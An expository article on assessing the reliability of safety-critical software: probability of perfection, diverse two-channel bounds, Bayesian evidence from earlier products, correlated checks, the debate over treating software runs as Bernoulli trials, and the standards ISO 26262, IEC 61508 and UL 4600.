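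The 90% is the hard part to justify. Bertolino and Strigini think it plausible for very simple programs, such as one that compares a sensor reading with a threshold, or for a narrow class of failures that a proof rules out. Even then, the figure should come from a record of how often similar programs, checked in the same way, turned out to have faults. They found that nobody was collecting suitable statistics. Proofs have since become much easier to produce, but perfection here means meeting the users' real requirements, which a written specification may not capture. A backup brake can also fail even if the software is perfect.

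A high probability of perfection also doesn't show how bad the software is if it has a fault. The Space Shuttle's software arrived with a bug that had more than a 1% chance of causing an error at start-up, and Ariane 5's guidance fault was certain to destroy the rocket. One realistic test can expose a fault as severe as Ariane's, so Bertolino and Strigini want evidence from testing as well as evidence of perfection.

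The probability of perfection is particularly useful for software with two channels. Engineers cannot simply multiply the channels' failure probabilities. In a 1986 experiment that Daniels and Tudor (2022) describe in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, even separately written programs failed together substantially more often than expected. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a conventional channel A and a channel B simple enough to be "possibly perfect". The bound is

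$$P(\text{both fail}) \le P(\text{A fails})\times P(\text{B is not perfect}).$$

A and B can both fail on a demand only if A fails and B contains a fault. Whether B contains a fault is settled before the demand arrives, so it doesn't depend on which demand it is. If A fails once in 1,000 demands and B has a 1% chance of containing a fault, the two fail together at most once in 100,000 demands on average. This bound depends on the true probabilities, but assessors have only estimates, and both estimates may be wrong for the same reason.

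### Evidence from earlier products

A company's record with similar products is another source of evidence. In *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence*, Littlewood and Wright (1995) assume that each product in a family has its own failure probability, drawn from a distribution that nobody knows exactly. Experience with earlier products gives information about that distribution, and so about the next product.

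In one hypothetical example, three earlier products had each handled ten million demands without failing, and the task was to calculate the chance that a new product would get through its next ten million. With one set of vague starting beliefs, the chance was 6% with no evidence, 75% given only the earlier products' record, 96% given only an equally long failure-free record for the new product itself, and 99% given both. Adding the earlier products' record to the new product's own therefore cut the chance of failure from 4% to 1%. That reduction is worth having because the data cost little, but the earlier products' record is a poor substitute for testing the new product.

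Running the same three products for longer would hardly help. Littlewood and Wright conjecture that the 75% reflects a three-in-four limit for three flawless predecessors, so assessors need records from more products. Strong starting beliefs can also outweigh the evidence. Someone who assumes that the family's average failure probability is at most one in ten million starts at 99.97%, and the three clean records barely change that figure.

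### When two checks share a mistake

Here, two checks are independent if one is no more likely to miss a fault when the other has missed it. Suppose engineers build a brake simulator and a fault tree from the same wiring diagram, which shows a separate power supply for each brake channel. In the real car, both channels share one supply. The simulated car passes every test with one channel disabled, and the fault tree gives a tiny probability of losing both channels. The results agree because both come from the same wrong diagram.

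If two checks each miss 20% of dangerous brake faults and are independent, 4% of those faults get past both. But if half of each check's misses come from the same errors in the diagram, about 11% get past both. Adding more checks based on the diagram could never bring this below 10%, whereas someone tracing the wires in a finished car might find the shared supply in an afternoon.

Proofs and tests can share a specification in the same way. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modelled a case that combines clean tests with a proof that the software meets its specification. If the specification is wrong, the judge that decides whether each test passed is more likely to be wrong too. In one reasonably plausible example, adding the proof cut the remaining doubt to a third of its previous level. In other examples, a successful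 proof lowered confidence in the system.

For example, suppose engineers are 90% sure that the specification is right and think the car has a 50% chance of being safe. If the specification is right, safe cars always pass the tests and unsafe ones pass 1% of the time. If it demands too little, every car passes. If the car passes, the probability that it is safe rises to about 90%.

The engineers then attempt a proof. If the specification is right, the proof would succeed for no unsafe cars and only 20% of safe ones, since most safe cars have some harmless fault. If the specification is weak, the proof always succeeds. A successful proof therefore raises the probability that the specification is weak from 18% to 53%, and the probability that the car is safe falls to 74%. Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether this happens when experts judge real systems. The obvious precaution is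 to have someone check the specification separately.

### Do failure probabilities make sense for software?

Daniels and Tudor argue that the usual statistics are wrong for most software because they treat every run as a coin toss with fixed odds. They describe a program that works 65,535 times and is then certain to fail, because its counter overflows on the next run. Another program mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without a failure, then fails on 29 February 2020.

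Ladkin replies in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* (2022) that these examples break the rules of the method. The runs must be independent, so a program that carries a counter from one run to the next does not qualify unless testers reset it. In *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* (2022), Littlewood and Strigini call the leap-day case a textbook sampling mistake. They add that the method worked for the protection software of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor, whose reliability target was modest.

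The replies successfully defend the mathematics, but the example of the overflowing counter still matters in practice. Resetting the program before each run makes the runs independent, but it also hides an overflow like the one in the Boeing 787's counter. The result then applies to a device that resets before every demand, like the reactor shutdown device in Ladkin's example, but not to a computer that runs for months.

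Daniels and Tudor would rely on formal methods and on disciplined development under DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software. They report that in nearly 30 years, no airliner in passenger service had been lost because software developed under this standard or its predecessor failed to implement its requirements. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this is itself a statistical argument, and is incomplete without an estimate of how likely the next aircraft is to do as well. The record also excludes accidents caused by wrong requirements. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, a sensor failed and the software pushed the nose down, as its requirements specified.

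### What current standards require

The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 requires calculations from the design, such as the latent-fault metric. It also grades hazards partly by how well a driver could control the car. In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2016) suggest that a car whose passenger might be asleep may deserve no credit for driver control.

The published edition of IEC 61508 (2010), a general standard for electronic safety systems, has an annex that lists how much failure-free operation would support a claim for software already in use. For the strictest level in continuous operation, it gives three billion hours at 95% confidence, or about 340,000 years for one copy. The annex is guidance, and Ladkin and his critics agree that nobody should apply its figures without checking the assumptions.

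The 61508 Association expects the third edition of IEC 61508 in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). Voting on Part 2, which covers hardware, closed on 13 November 2026. According to IEC's summaries of the changes, Part 2 adds requirements on diagnostic functions, which can detect failed backups, and on common-cause failures, such as the loss of a shared power supply. Part 1 adds requirements on the independence of assurance activities, and Part 7 revises the annex on software "proven in use".

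UL 4600, a standard for products that operate without human supervision, is built around the safety case. In *The Importance of Safety Invariants in Robustness Testing Autonomy Systems*, Zizyte, Hutchison and colleagues report that the standard's 2020 edition required both fault injection and runtime monitoring, and they recommend using the two together. When they injected bad values into the software of an unmanned ground vehicle, they found 27 bugs. Watching only for software crashes would have revealed five of them. The other 22 were found because a monitor was also checking rules for safe behaviour.

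UL's standard *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) states that its requirements are necessary but may not be sufficient, and that design teams are expected to add to its lists of topics. A developer can therefore address every listed item and still have an incomplete safety case.
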